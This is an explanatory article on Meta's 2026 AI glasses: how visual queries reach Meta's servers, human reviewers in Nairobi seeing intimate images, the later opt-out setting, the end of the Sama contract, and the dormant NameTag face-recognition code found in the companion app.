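# Meta's $299 AI Glasses and the Kylie Jenner Edition

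## Meta's camera glasses before 2026

On 23 June 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began selling Meta Glasses, which look like ordinary glasses but have a camera, microphones and speakers and let the wearer talk to an AI assistant. Meta had sold camera glasses since 2021, but always under the Ray-Ban or Oakley name. The new line starts at $299 and includes a frame that Kylie Jenner, the reality television star and cosmetics entrepreneur, helped design. According to MacRumors' *Meta Launches Its Own $299 Smart Glasses Ahead of Apple's Debut* (2026), the glasses started at $80 less than the latest Ray-Ban model, and Meta was trying to widen its lead before Apple entered the market. The launch came during a public argument about what happens to the pictures such glasses take.

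### What is in the frame

Most of Meta's AI glasses, including the new line, are displayless, meaning the lenses have no screen and the assistant answers only by sound. On most models, the camera is in one front corner of the frame and a small white light, the capture LED, is in the other. The LED shows people nearby that the camera is capturing. The button that takes a picture is on the right arm, according to Be My Eyes, a service for blind people that works with the glasses. The speakers are "open-ear", so they play sound towards the ear without plugging it, and the wearer can still hear their surroundings.

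*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta as having five microphones, two speakers, 32 gigabytes of storage and a 160 milliamp-hour battery. A phone battery commonly holds more than twenty times as much charge. A large AI model would drain the glasses' battery long before it finished anything useful, so the heavy computing has to happen elsewhere.

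The product also relies on a companion app on the wearer's phone and on Meta's servers. Without them, wearers can still take photos and videos and play audio from the phone over Bluetooth, as Meta's *How to use AI glasses* explains, but they can't use the assistant, Meta AI, which needs an internet connection.

Meta (2026) describes the capture LED as a signal that the wearer is taking pictures for the gallery, their own collection. The light blinks briefly for a photo and throughout a video. It has no off switch, and all models since the second generation disable the camera if they detect that something is blocking the LED. Gallery pictures stay on the glasses until the wearer imports them to the phone.

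### The path of a question

In a visual query, the wearer asks the assistant a question, and the glasses take a picture and send it away for analysis. For example, the wearer might look at a houseplant and ask, "Hey Meta, how much water does this need?"

@Scale's *Advancing AI Wearables* (2025) describes how the Ray-Ban Meta handles a spoken request. A low-power chip in the frame is used only to detect the wake word, "Hey Meta". The main processor then takes over and runs several small models, including one that turns speech into text and one that reads printed words. The frame sends its data to the companion app on the phone, which relays it to Meta's servers. A much larger model there, which accepts images as well as text, generates an answer and can use a search engine and a memory of earlier conversations. The answer returns through the phone and plays from the glasses' speakers.

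*Lumos* (Shenoy, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a research system built at Meta and explains why it doesn't send the full photo to a server and do all the processing there. A full-size photo of about 3,000 by 4,000 pixels can take several seconds to upload. A thumbnail of 450 by 600 pixels takes a few hundred milliseconds, but small print on it is illegible, even to a person. With the thumbnail alone, the model on the server correctly answered only 52% of questions about text in the scene.

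While the thumbnail uploads, *Lumos* reads the text from the full-size photo on the device and sends the words separately. To reduce processing, a first model finds the part of the picture that probably matters, such as a label in the wearer's hand or a line under a pointing finger, and crops away the rest. Accuracy rose to 80%, and the round trip took five seconds or less on average. *Lumos* was a research system, so the glasses on sale may not match these figures. But the 2025 engineering account describes the same techniques in the Ray-Ban Meta. It also describes software that anticipates requests, for example by starting to get the camera ready before the wearer finishes saying "take a photo".

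Working this quickly uses power. Drawing too much at once from such a small battery can cause a brownout, in which the device briefly loses power. If the frame gets too hot, the glasses may slow down or prevent filming.

Meta also keeps a record of visual queries. It tells users on a help page that they can review the request, the image and the answer in the companion app. The image does not appear in the wearer's camera roll, but Meta stores it, as Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* pointed out. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company keeps voice recordings and transcripts for up to a year by default, unless the wearer deletes them sooner. If its systems detect that the assistant woke by accident, Meta deletes the recording within 90 days. Because other pictures from the same camera stay with the wearer, someone who does not know that Meta stores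 query images can easily assume that everything is private.

### From Google Glass to the Ray-Ban Display

Google had tried to sell a face-worn computer a decade earlier. Google Glass, announced in April 2012, had a camera and a small prism that displayed a screen in front of one eye. The first buyers, whom Google called Explorers, received theirs in April 2013, and the reaction that year was hostile. Some businesses put up signs against the device, and Las Vegas casinos banned it. Privacy advocates warned that wearers could record conversations secretly or identify strangers by their faces. Google blocked face-recognition apps, but in July 2013 the programmer Stephen Balaban got around the block by building a separate operating system for the device. People began calling wearers "Glassholes". In February 2014 a woman wearing Glass reported being assaulted in a San Francisco bar, where witnesses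 suggested that other customers had feared being on camera. Google opened sales to the American public that spring and ended them in January 2015, though a version for workplaces lasted until 2023.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, made its Ray-Ban Stories without a screen. They looked like sunglasses and weighed only about five grams more than the original Wayfarer, Ray-Ban's best-known frame, according to Facebook (2021). This first model already had the capture LED. *Facebook releases highly anticipated $299 smart glasses* (Gurman and Nix, 2021) described a product for taking photos rather than for augmented reality, which lays digital images over the wearer's view. It called the glasses a direct rival to Spectacles, Snapchat's camera glasses. Ray-Ban Stories accepted voice commands but could not answer questions about what the wearer was looking at.

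The next model, now known as the Ray-Ban Meta Gen 1, went on sale in October 2023 with a better camera and livestreaming to Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Introducing the New Ray-Ban* (2023) also promised Meta AI, though only as a test version in the United States. The assistant could not answer questions about what the camera saw until April 2024, when Meta announced that feature.

Meta's range grew quickly in 2025. UploadVR's *The Regular Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Get A Gen 2 Upgrade* (2025) reported that an Oakley model, the HSTN, had reached the shops by August. In September Meta released the Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2, which looked much the same as its predecessor but lasted up to eight hours on a charge, almost twice as long. The Meta Ray-Ban Display followed later that month. Like Google's earlier glasses, it had a screen, this time inside the lens and off to one side. It came with a wristband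 that reads the electrical activity of the muscles, so the wearer can scroll and click with small finger movements (Meta, 2025).

| Model | On sale | US starting price | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Glass (Explorer Edition) | April 2013, first deliveries | $1,500 | Screen and 5-megapixel camera at the eye |
| Ray-Ban Stories | 9 September 2021 | $299 | Ordinary frame, no screen, two 5-megapixel cameras |
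| Ray-Ban Meta Gen 1 | 17 October 2023 | $299 | 12-megapixel camera, livestreaming, Meta AI |
| Oakley Meta HSTN | By August 2025 | $400 | Sharper "3K" video, longer battery life |
| Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2 | 17 September 2025 | $379 | The same two improvements in Ray-Ban frames |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | 30 September 2025 | $799 with wristband | Screen in one lens |

Meta had already charged $299 for camera glasses in 2021 and 2023, and it kept the Gen 1 on sale from $299 after the Gen 2 arrived. In June 2026, it offered Gen 2 hardware at that price for the first time, according to UploadVR's *Meta Launches Cheaper Smart Glasses Without Ray-Ban Branding*.

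### What EssilorLuxottica brings

Every Meta model in the table is a joint product with EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian company that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. When the two firms announced their collaboration in September 2020, EssilorLuxottica (2020) said Facebook would contribute its apps and technology, Luxottica its brands and its position in the eyewear trade, and Essilor its lenses. The lenses matter because many people who would wear such glasses all day need a prescription, and a technology company has no experience of filling one. EssilorLuxottica also owns the shop chains LensCrafters and Sunglass Hut, where customers can try on frames before buying.

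The eyewear company's staff worked with Facebook's on Ray-Ban Stories from first concept to final design. The shape of the frame determined much of the engineering, including the charging contacts in the hinges. The company also manufactures the new Meta Glasses, although they carry none of its brands.

In July 2025 Meta bought a stake in its partner EssilorLuxottica. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Invests $3.5 Billion in EssilorLuxottica for AI Glasses* (2025), citing unnamed people familiar with the deal, put the stake at just under 3%, worth about €3 billion, and said that Meta was considering an increase to around 5%. The stake is too small to give Meta control, but Retail TouchPoints' *Meta Takes $3.5 Billion Stake in Smart Glasses Manufacturer EssilorLuxottica* (2025) argued that it was valuable because it gave Meta closer access to manufacturing data and a worldwide distribution network. The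 two companies had already extended their partnership in September 2024, so the purchase probably tied Meta more tightly to a supplier that it could not easily replace.

### Seven million pairs

News reports often give Meta's sales for 2025 as about 7 million pairs, a figure that comes from the manufacturer, EssilorLuxottica. Its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026), published on 11 February 2026, put sales of AI glasses at "more than 7 million units" for the year, counting Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta together.

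Road to VR's *Meta Sold Over 7 Million Smart Glasses Last Year* described sales as "effectively tripling", because EssilorLuxottica had announced in February 2025 that it had sold 2 million pairs since late 2023. But those 2 million took about sixteen months to sell and the 7 million took twelve, so average monthly sales rose to between four and five times their earlier level.

EssilorLuxottica, which has €28.5 billion in yearly revenue, reported revenue growth at constant exchange rates of 7.3% in the first half of 2025 and 15.2% in the second. It credited the AI glasses with boosting growth in the second half, but also named them, along with American tariffs, as a factor that weighed on its operating margin.

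### Why these sold and Glass did not

The obvious explanation is appearance. Meta's glasses looked like ordinary Wayfarers, whereas Google Glass was conspicuous from across a room. Meta's engineers considered looks and weight essential to the product's success, and leaving out the screen gave them far less hardware to conceal. Meta's glasses also started at a fifth of the price of Google's.

This cannot fully explain it, because Ray-Ban Stories had the same looks and the same $299 price and sold poorly. PC Gamer's *These Ray-Ban Meta Smart Glasses* blamed weak battery life and poor recording. A famous eyewear partner was not enough either. In March 2014 Luxottica agreed to design frames for Google Glass, and ten months later Google stopped selling it. An ordinary appearance seems to have been necessary, but people also wanted a good camera and a battery that lasted.

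It is difficult to say how much the assistant contributed to sales. They rose sharply after Meta AI learned to use the camera, which is consistent with people buying the glasses for the AI. But 2025 also brought the Oakley frames, better batteries and sales in more countries, and yearly sales totals don't show how much each change contributed. EssilorLuxottica's chief executive, Francesco Milleri, and deputy, Paul du Saillant, called their "iconic brands" a "powerful driver of demand". They may be right, but their company owns the brands and has an interest in saying so. Meta Glasses offer a better test of the brand's effect than any earlier product because they have nearly the same hardware without the Ray-Ban name.

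The glasses' ordinary look is a disadvantage for bystanders, the people their cameras and microphones pick up. In 2013 anyone who disliked Google Glass could at least spot it and object or walk away. Someone facing a pair of camera-equipped Wayfarers has little besides the capture LED to alert them, and the LED doesn't show where a picture goes afterwards.

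## Human reviewers of images from the glasses, February to April 2026

On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi were looking at intimate pictures and videos from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The workers were data annotators, people paid to label or rate images, sound or AI answers so that engineers can improve a model. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* reports that they worked for Sama, an outsourcing company under contract to Meta. For some visual queries, a person looked at the picture after the glasses sent it to Meta's servers.

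According to *Avslöjandet gav eko över hela världen* ("The exposé echoed around the world") (Wiklander, 2026), the reporters had travelled to Kenya to look into something else. Together with Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist based in Kenya, they interviewed more than 30 Sama employees at various levels of the company. Several annotated video, images or speech for Meta, while some had worked on projects unrelated to the glasses. The reporters also spoke to former Meta employees in the United States who had watched annotation in progress.

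The annotators described people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. They had also seen wearers watching pornography, and bank cards and private documents held up to the camera. One worker said of the wearers, "I don’t think they know, because if they knew they wouldn’t be recording," in the translation that Fortune (2026) printed.

### How strong the evidence is

The reporters did not get into the area where the annotators work or see the material. They relied on what people told them, partly because Sama's security rules stop workers from bringing in any device that could record a screen. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* adds that Sama's employment contracts typically included non-disclosure agreements, and that annotators could not refuse the work without risking their jobs.

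There are still good reasons to believe that intimate images from the glasses reached human reviewers. The reporters had many witnesses, including some from Meta's own side, and Meta has confirmed that contractors review images from the glasses. It is much harder to say how common the intimate images were, because nobody has published a count and an annotator who looks at pictures all day will remember the shocking ones best. Owners therefore can't use the testimony to estimate how likely it is that a reviewer saw an intimate image of theirs.

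### Which pictures a reviewer can see

Most photos people take with the glasses never enter this system. When the wearer presses the button or says "take a photo", the picture goes to the gallery. Importing it moves it to the phone's own photos app and removes it from the glasses. The companion app holds a temporary copy during the transfer and clears it soon afterwards, according to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* stresses that neither Meta nor its contractors view these pictures and that Meta does not train its models on them.

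A Meta spokesperson said in 2025 that images from the glasses stay on the phone and are not used to train AI unless the wearer shares them with Meta AI, a cloud service or another company's product, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025). According to a privacy Q&A hosted by Sunglass Hut, the EssilorLuxottica shop chain, anything posted to Facebook or Instagram also falls under those sites' ordinary rules, which Meta enforces partly with human reviewers.

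Visual queries work differently because the picture goes to Meta. The company sends a portion of the assistant's answers to contractors, who rate whether each one was useful or accurate and must see the picture to judge an answer about it. Live AI, available in the United States and Canada, lets the wearer hold a continuous conversation during which the assistant can receive video from the camera. UploadVR reported that clips from these sessions can also reach reviewers.

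The picture taken after "Hey Meta, take a photo" is private, but a stranger may examine the one taken after "Hey Meta, what is this?" A wearer could easily miss the distinction because the camera and the light behave in much the same way in both cases. Even the first command is not wholly private. Meta's *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses* says that trained reviewers can check a voice command to see whether the glasses took the photo.

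Fortune's statement that the footage came from users "who opt into data sharing for AI training purposes" makes the choice sound more deliberate than it was. *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (MacRumors, 2025) reported that Meta emailed owners in April 2025 to say the assistant's use of the camera would always be on unless they turned off "Hey Meta" altogether. From then on, owners shared images whenever they asked the assistant about something in view. The app offers a separate choice about "Additional Data", but this covers how people use the device and, Meta explains, excludes photos and videos from the glasses. An owner could therefore decline to share Additional Data and still have pictures sent for review.

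### How the glasses take a picture nobody asked for

Some of the images may have come from wearers who did not know they had made a request. UploadVR traced this to a change that made the assistant more pleasant to use. When visual queries arrived in early 2024, the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before asking the question. The glasses would take a picture by accident only if they wrongly detected both the wake phrase and the unusual wording that followed it.

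Late in 2024 Meta stopped requiring the formula, which removed the second safeguard. The assistant began to infer from the request whether it needed a picture, so "Hey Meta, translate this menu" was enough. If the glasses mistakenly detect "Hey Meta", any remark that sounds like a question about something nearby can trigger the camera.

Some mishearing is unavoidable. A wake-word detector scores how closely a sound resembles the wake phrase and responds when the score is high enough. If engineers raise that threshold, the glasses respond to less stray conversation but also miss more real requests.

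In an invented example, a wearer stands at a bedroom mirror while their partner changes behind them. The wearer says, "Hey, met a friend of yours today. Does this shirt look all right?"

1. The low-power chip in the frame takes "Hey, met a" for "Hey Meta" and wakes the main processor.
2. The glasses turn the rest into text. The assistant treats the remark about the shirt as a visual query, and the camera takes a picture of the mirror, with the half-dressed partner in it. The capture LED lights up.
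3. The picture travels through the phone to Meta's servers. The model there produces an answer about the shirt, which plays from the speakers.
4. Meta stores the picture. It is not in the wearer's camera roll, so they would have to look through the assistant's history in the companion app to find it.
5. Meta selects this exchange, among others, for human review. Software blurs the faces it detects.
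6. An annotator opens the picture to judge whether the answer about the shirt was any good. The partner's face may be blurred, but the rest of the partner is not.

The wearer gets a clue at the third step, when the glasses unexpectedly start talking, but might reasonably take this for a harmless glitch. Neither person could learn about the last two steps from anything in the room.

A misheard phrase explains a single picture better than a video. A video can reach a reviewer through the assistant only if a Live AI session is running, and it is more likely that the wearer started the session on purpose and forgot about it. Some wearers may also have known that the camera was on. UploadVR's explanation of how accidents happen is convincing, but no one has measured what share of the intimate images were accidents.

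### Meta's defence

Meta said that its terms disclose human review and that contractors see only what users choose to share, after it has been filtered. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) reported this reply on 5 March in *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny*. By then, British and Irish regulators had written to the company. A federal lawsuit in the United States also quickly followed the investigation. A Meta spokesperson told Engadget that the company used contractors to improve people's experience, "as many other companies do".

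The argument from choice is reasonable when someone holds up a plant and asks what it is, but weak when the capture is accidental, since the wearer in the bedroom did not choose to record. Disclosure in the terms also does not help the partner, who may never have owned a Meta product. The Next Web complained that Meta's privacy policy covered how its AI systems processed owners' footage but said little about the people who looked at it.

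Meta also said that it filters images before review and blurs faces and number plates. The annotators replied that the filter sometimes fails. The Next Web wrote that the footage "was not anonymised before review", which overstates what the annotators claimed.

That complaint is believable, because software has to find a face before it can blur it. Poor light, an unusual angle or a hand across the mouth makes a face harder to find, and people at home are often badly lit and rarely facing the camera. Better face detection would still leave naked bodies visible, and the filter would have to recognise bank cards and letters to hide those. Even with the face blurred, someone who knew the person might identify them from the room.

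Meta also said that the LED always lights when the camera captures an image. UploadVR agreed, but the complaint was about what happened to the images after the glasses captured them.

### What other companies allow

Meta was right that its rivals use human reviewers. Contractors have reviewed people's exchanges with Amazon's Alexa, Google's Gemini and Apple's Siri. In 2019 Bloomberg revealed that contractors had heard intimate bedside conversations through Amazon's Echo speakers, and The Guardian reported that contractors had heard similar conversations through Siri.

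The companies give users different amounts of control over human review. Apple made human review of Siri opt-in after The Guardian's report. Google lets Gemini users opt out. Amazon introduced an opt-out for Alexa in August 2019, though it has given users less choice about storage. Under Meta's 2025 rule, the company saves voice recordings by default and owners cannot refuse. EMARKETER's *Ray-Ban Smart Glasses users lose opt-out as Meta prioritizes AI training* compared this rule to Amazon's approach.

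When the Swedish investigation appeared, owners could not opt out of human review of their visual queries except by giving up the feature. Meta gave owners less choice than Apple and Google did, while selling a more intrusive device. The glasses point wherever the wearer is facing, whereas a phone usually has to be pointed at something and a bedside speaker can overhear a couple but not see them.

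The difference between opt-in and opt-out matters most for people who have never heard of human review, because an opt-out rule includes their recordings until they find the setting, while Apple's opt-in rule leaves those recordings out.

### What owners can switch off now

Meta added an opt-out in late September 2026, almost seven months after the investigation (Bell, 2026, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*). The setting, called "Store visual data from AI experiences", covers images the glasses take for visual queries and Live AI. If the owner turns it off, Meta does not store those images, let people view them or use them for training, according to *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (The News International, 2026). With the setting off, the picture in the bedroom example would still reach Meta's servers and the assistant would still comment on the shirt,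 but Meta would do nothing further with the picture.

Owners can find the setting in the companion app's glasses settings, under "Experiences" and then Meta AI. Meta also offers the choice during set-up and through a notification in the app. Meta warns that switching it off may reduce the availability of visual reminders, in which the assistant remembers something the wearer has seen. It makes no difference to people who use the glasses mainly for music, calls and translation.

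| Data | Where it goes | Human review | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery photos and videos | Glasses, then phone | No, unless the owner shares them | Keep cloud storage off and avoid sharing |
| Pictures for visual queries | Meta's servers | Possible by default | Turn off "Store visual data from AI experiences" |
| Video from Live AI | Meta's servers | Possible by default | Use the same setting |
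| Voice requests to the assistant | Meta's servers, for up to a year by default | Possible | Delete recordings in the app |

The setting applies only to future images, not to pictures Meta has already processed. It does not cover voice interactions or anything the owner shares with Meta AI through Messenger or Instagram. It also excludes metadata, or information about an image. Meta counts text descriptions written by its AI as metadata, so a description of what was in a bedroom could remain after the picture is gone.

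Gallery pictures have a separate control on the "Cloud media" page, under the companion app's glasses privacy settings. In *4 Ray-Ban Meta privacy settings you should change before wearing them*, Parvez (2026) recommended disabling both cloud storage and AI training, to protect other people as much as the owner.

Only the owner can make these choices. A bystander who appears in a visual query cannot opt out through the companion app and usually cannot know what the owner selected. By November 2026, US senators were asking whether Meta was using images of strangers to train its AI, according to *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026). The September setting addresses part of what the Swedish investigation raised, since an owner can now keep the assistant without accepting human review of its pictures. However, the setting protects the partner in the bedroom only if the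 owner has used it.

### Meta ends the contract with Sama

Less than two months after the investigation, Meta ended its contract with Sama, the annotators' employer. On 16 April 2026, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi. The Next Web reported that they had six days' notice.

Not all of the 1,108 workers Sama was laying off reviewed images from the glasses. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that most of them, though not all, were tied to the lost Meta contract, which it described as a major content and data annotation contract. Neither Meta nor Sama has published how many people handled images from the glasses.

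After Sama tried and failed to save the work, its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, first explained the loss by saying that "client programs evolve", in a statement quoted in Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026). Meta instead said that Sama did not meet its standards, but did not specify which ones. Sama rejected this and said that Meta had never notified it of any failure.

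Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, which represents data workers, alleged that Meta was punishing the workers for talking and that the standards in question were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to that allegation.

The timing is consistent with Wambalo's account, but also with others. A client might drop a supplier whose staff had discussed confidential material with journalists, and call that a failure of standards, without intending to punish anyone, though the result for the workers would be the same. Meta and Sama also had a difficult history, with former Facebook content moderators fighting both companies in court since 2022 over low pay and poor mental health support, according to an Associated Press report carried by WHIO. Meta's explanation would be easier to assess if the company had named the standard it said Sama had missed.

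Human review continued after the contract ended. Under the setting that Meta introduced in September, people can still view images from visual queries unless the owner turns storage off, according to The News International.

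## The face-recognition code found in the app, June 2026

In December 2010, long before it sold glasses, Facebook began offering Tag Suggestions, which recognised friends' faces in the photos people uploaded and suggested their names. The software had computed a template for each friend, a set of numbers describing the face, from photos in which other users had tagged that person. It compared each face in a new photo with those templates, and the uploader confirmed a name with a click.

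The friend might never have agreed to this. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get a person's written consent before it collects a scan of their face. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, so a company with millions of users in the state could owe billions of dollars. Facebook users in Illinois sued the company under the act in 2015. It settled for $650 million, and a federal judge approved the deal in February 2021.

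That November, days after taking the name Meta, the company shut the system down and promised to delete the face templates of more than a billion people, citing "growing societal concerns". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says Meta stopped only after facing the legal and financial consequences, and the timing fits that explanation at least as well as Meta's. In February 2022 Texas sued over the system's past use under the state's own biometric law, and in July 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years.

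Meta acknowledged at the time that, after the shutdown, Facebook's spoken photo descriptions for blind users could no longer name the people pictured. The company never gave up the technology altogether. In October 2024 it began testing face matching to catch scam ads that misuse celebrities' pictures and to help people who were locked out of their accounts.

### The plans that leaked in February

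On 13 February 2026 The New York Times reported, citing internal documents and people involved, that Meta wanted to bring face recognition to its glasses as soon as that year. Staff called the feature Name Tag, and it appears as NameTag in the code. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), which summarised the report, Meta had discussed a release since early 2025. A document from May 2025 described a plan to offer the feature first to people attending a conference for the blind and then to the general public, but the conference release never happened.

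Meta had not decided whom the glasses should recognise. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) describes two versions that engineers had considered, one that would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms and another that could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. In a country where so many people have public accounts, the second version would come close to letting a wearer look up anyone.

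According to one memo in the documents, Meta would launch "during a dynamic political environment", when hostile civil society groups "would have their resources focused on other concerns". The memo does not prove that Meta had decided to launch, and the company told the Times that it was "still thinking through options". But it is hard to read the passage as anything but a plan to avoid scrutiny, and it has made Meta's later assurances harder to accept.

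Despite the hope expressed in the memo that these groups would be distracted, 64 organisations sent a letter of protest on 31 March to Meta, EssilorLuxottica and several American authorities, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed it. A second letter followed on 13 April from 75 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, domestic violence charities, trade unions and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. In the text published by ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), the signatories ask Meta to promise never to release face recognition on any wearable device. They also ask it to disclose known cases of stalking or abuse involving its glasses, and any talks with immigration and other law enforcement agencies about using them.

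The April letter rejects the safeguards that most campaigns of this kind ask for. It argues that design changes and opt-outs cannot solve the problem when the person at risk is someone the wearer happens to look at. An abuser could find a partner who had moved away, for instance, or an opponent of abortion could stand outside a clinic and identify the people who go in.

The letter's best evidence comes from 2024, when two Harvard students used Ray-Ban Meta glasses and PimEyes, a commercial search engine for faces, to identify strangers on the Boston subway in real time. The students had to connect several services themselves, whereas NameTag would have come with the glasses. That difference weakens a reply Meta might make, that a limited feature would add little danger because a determined wearer can already identify strangers. The letter's claim that the feature would let wearers "profile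 every person they encounter" applies only to the broader of the two versions, and overstates even that one.

### How NameTag was built to recognise a face

On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that much of this system was already in the companion app. The researcher Buchodi documented the same code that day. Android Authority (2026) noted that the feature did not appear to be enabled and that Meta had added core parts of it as early as January, a month before the Times report.

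WIRED's headline figure was more than 50 million downloads of the app. This is several times the number of Meta's glasses in use, because the app is also the general Meta AI chatbot. Many of the phones that had the code had never been connected to the glasses.

From the code, WIRED and Buchodi reconstructed the path that a picture from the glasses would take:

1. **Detection.** A first AI model looks for faces in the picture and marks where each one is.
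2. **Alignment.** A second model crops each face and straightens it, so that the eyes and mouth fall in roughly the same places every time. Without this step, a tilted head could look like a different person.
3. **Encoding.** A third model turns the cropped face into a list of 2,048 numbers, the faceprint.
4. **Search.** The app compares the new faceprint with those in a database on the phone.
5. **Result.** If one of them is close enough, the app shows a "Person recognised" notification. If none is, the app saves the cropped face and its faceprint in a folder labelled "pending".

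Engineers train a face-recognition model on many photos of many people, adjusting it until it produces similar lists of numbers for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. This training determines what the 2,048 numbers measure, and none of them stands for anything as simple as the width of a nose. As a result, a faceprint can still match after a change of lighting or hairstyle, and a person whose faceprint leaks cannot replace it like a password.

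The last step attracted the most criticism. A product that only greets the wearer's friends has no obvious need to keep a record of everyone else. One innocent explanation is that a wearer may meet someone, learn their name later and want to attach it to the face. Meta declined to answer when WIRED asked how long the app would keep these records and whether they would ever go to Meta's servers, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026).

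### Working out a match

The search in the fourth step relies on cosine similarity, a standard way of comparing two lists of numbers. Each list can be treated as an arrow pointing from the origin, and the cosine measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. For faceprints **a** and **b**, each with *n* numbers, the formula is:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²))

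The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two arrows, so only direction counts. The answer is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In NameTag *n* was 2,048, but three numbers are enough to show how the calculation works.

In this invented example, suppose the phone holds faceprints for two people, David (1, 2, 2) and Ruth (2, 2, −1). The glasses take a picture of a man, and the encoder converts his face to (2, 3, 6).

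- For David, the top line is 1×2 + 2×3 + 2×6 = 20. The lengths are √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 and √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. The similarity is 20 ÷ 21, or about 0.95.
- For Ruth, the top line is 2×2 + 2×3 + (−1)×6 = 4. The lengths are again 3 and 7, so the similarity is 4 ÷ 21, or about 0.19.

The app then compares the best score with a threshold, above which it treats two faceprints as the same person. With an invented threshold of 0.6, the app identifies the man at the party as David and notifies the wearer. If David were not in the database, the best score would be Ruth's 0.19, and the app would put the man's face in the pending folder.

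No single face-matching threshold works for everyone. If it is too low, the glasses confuse people who look alike, and if it is too high, they fail to recognise someone who has grown a beard or is standing in a dark corner. Meta faces the same trade-off with the wake word, but a face-recognition mistake can attach the wrong name to a person.

### Why a larger database makes more mistakes

Each face stored in the database increases the chance that a stranger will be falsely matched to someone. If the probability of a false match in a single comparison is *p*, and the database holds *N* faces, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The table assumes that *p* is one in a million and that the wearer passes 200 strangers a day. Both figures are illustrative, and Meta has published no error rate for NameTag.

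| Faces in the database | Chance that a given stranger matches someone | Strangers wrongly matched, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.02, or one every 50 days |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 126 |
| 10,000,000 | More than 99.99% | Practically all 200 |

Facebook allows at most 5,000 friends, so an error rate that would be tolerable when searching a wearer's friends would make a search of all public accounts useless. To keep the risk at 0.5% with 10 million faces, the engineers would have to reduce *p* to one in two billion. Raising the threshold that far would make the glasses miss many people they should recognise.

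The calculation assumes that all comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match, but relatives resemble each other, and recognition systems make more mistakes with some groups than with others. If *p* were ten times as high for one group, a member of that group would have about a 5% chance, instead of 0.5%, of a false match in the 5,000-face database. The April letter says such errors are more common with Black and East Asian faces and notes that police have arrested innocent Black people after them. A wrong name at a party is less serious than a wrongful arrest, but a wrong name could matter a good deal if the wearer were a border agent or a stalker.

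Database size also affects where the search can run. If each of the 2,048 numbers in a faceprint takes up four bytes, a common format, one faceprint needs about 8 kilobytes. Five thousand would need about 40 megabytes, less than many phone games. A billion would need about 8 terabytes, far more than a phone can hold. The local database in the code therefore suits the version for people the wearer knows. For the wider version, Meta would have to search on its servers, compress the faceprints heavily or send each phone a selection.

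### What the tests established

EFF's technical team confirmed WIRED's findings by static analysis, which means reading a program's code without running it. Buchodi made two test runs and was able to trigger core parts of the dormant feature by hand, including the search of the local database.

Apps often contain abandoned experiments, so a few suggestive labels in the code would have been weak evidence. The two runs showed that NameTag had working models and a working search. Two runs are too few to show how accurate it was, and a recognition system that works in a researcher's test may still fail on a moving face in poor light.

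Nobody showed that Meta had activated NameTag for users, or observed it sending a phone the named faceprints that the app could search. Without those faceprints, the system could detect and encode a face but could not match it to a name. Meta also declined to tell WIRED whether it had already created the database of face profiles that NameTag would use. The most important question about the feature, whether the names would have come from the wearer or from Meta, therefore remains open.

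EFF wrote that the code could identify "strangers in public", which it could do if its database held faceprints drawn from public Instagram accounts. If the database held a few dozen people the wearer had added, the code could identify only them, although it would still measure everyone else's face.

### Meta's denials and the removal of the code

Before WIRED published, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, refused to explain how the system worked because, he said, "the feature does not exist". Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called WIRED's report "incredibly misleading" and "absolutely dishonest".

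On Friday 5 June, a day after the report, Meta released a version of the app without the recognition libraries, the "Person recognised" alert or the folder for unknown faces. The Next Web reported that a few fragments remained, including a label in an internal debugging menu and a dead link that would have opened a recognised person's profile. Meta did not tell WIRED why it had removed the code or whether it had planned the removal before the report. The timing could be a coincidence, but that is unlikely.

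The following Monday, Stone called the feature "purely exploratory" and said Meta had made no final decision. The security blog Hive Security quotes a company statement that "nothing has shipped to consumers" and reports that Meta says it is not building a central face database.

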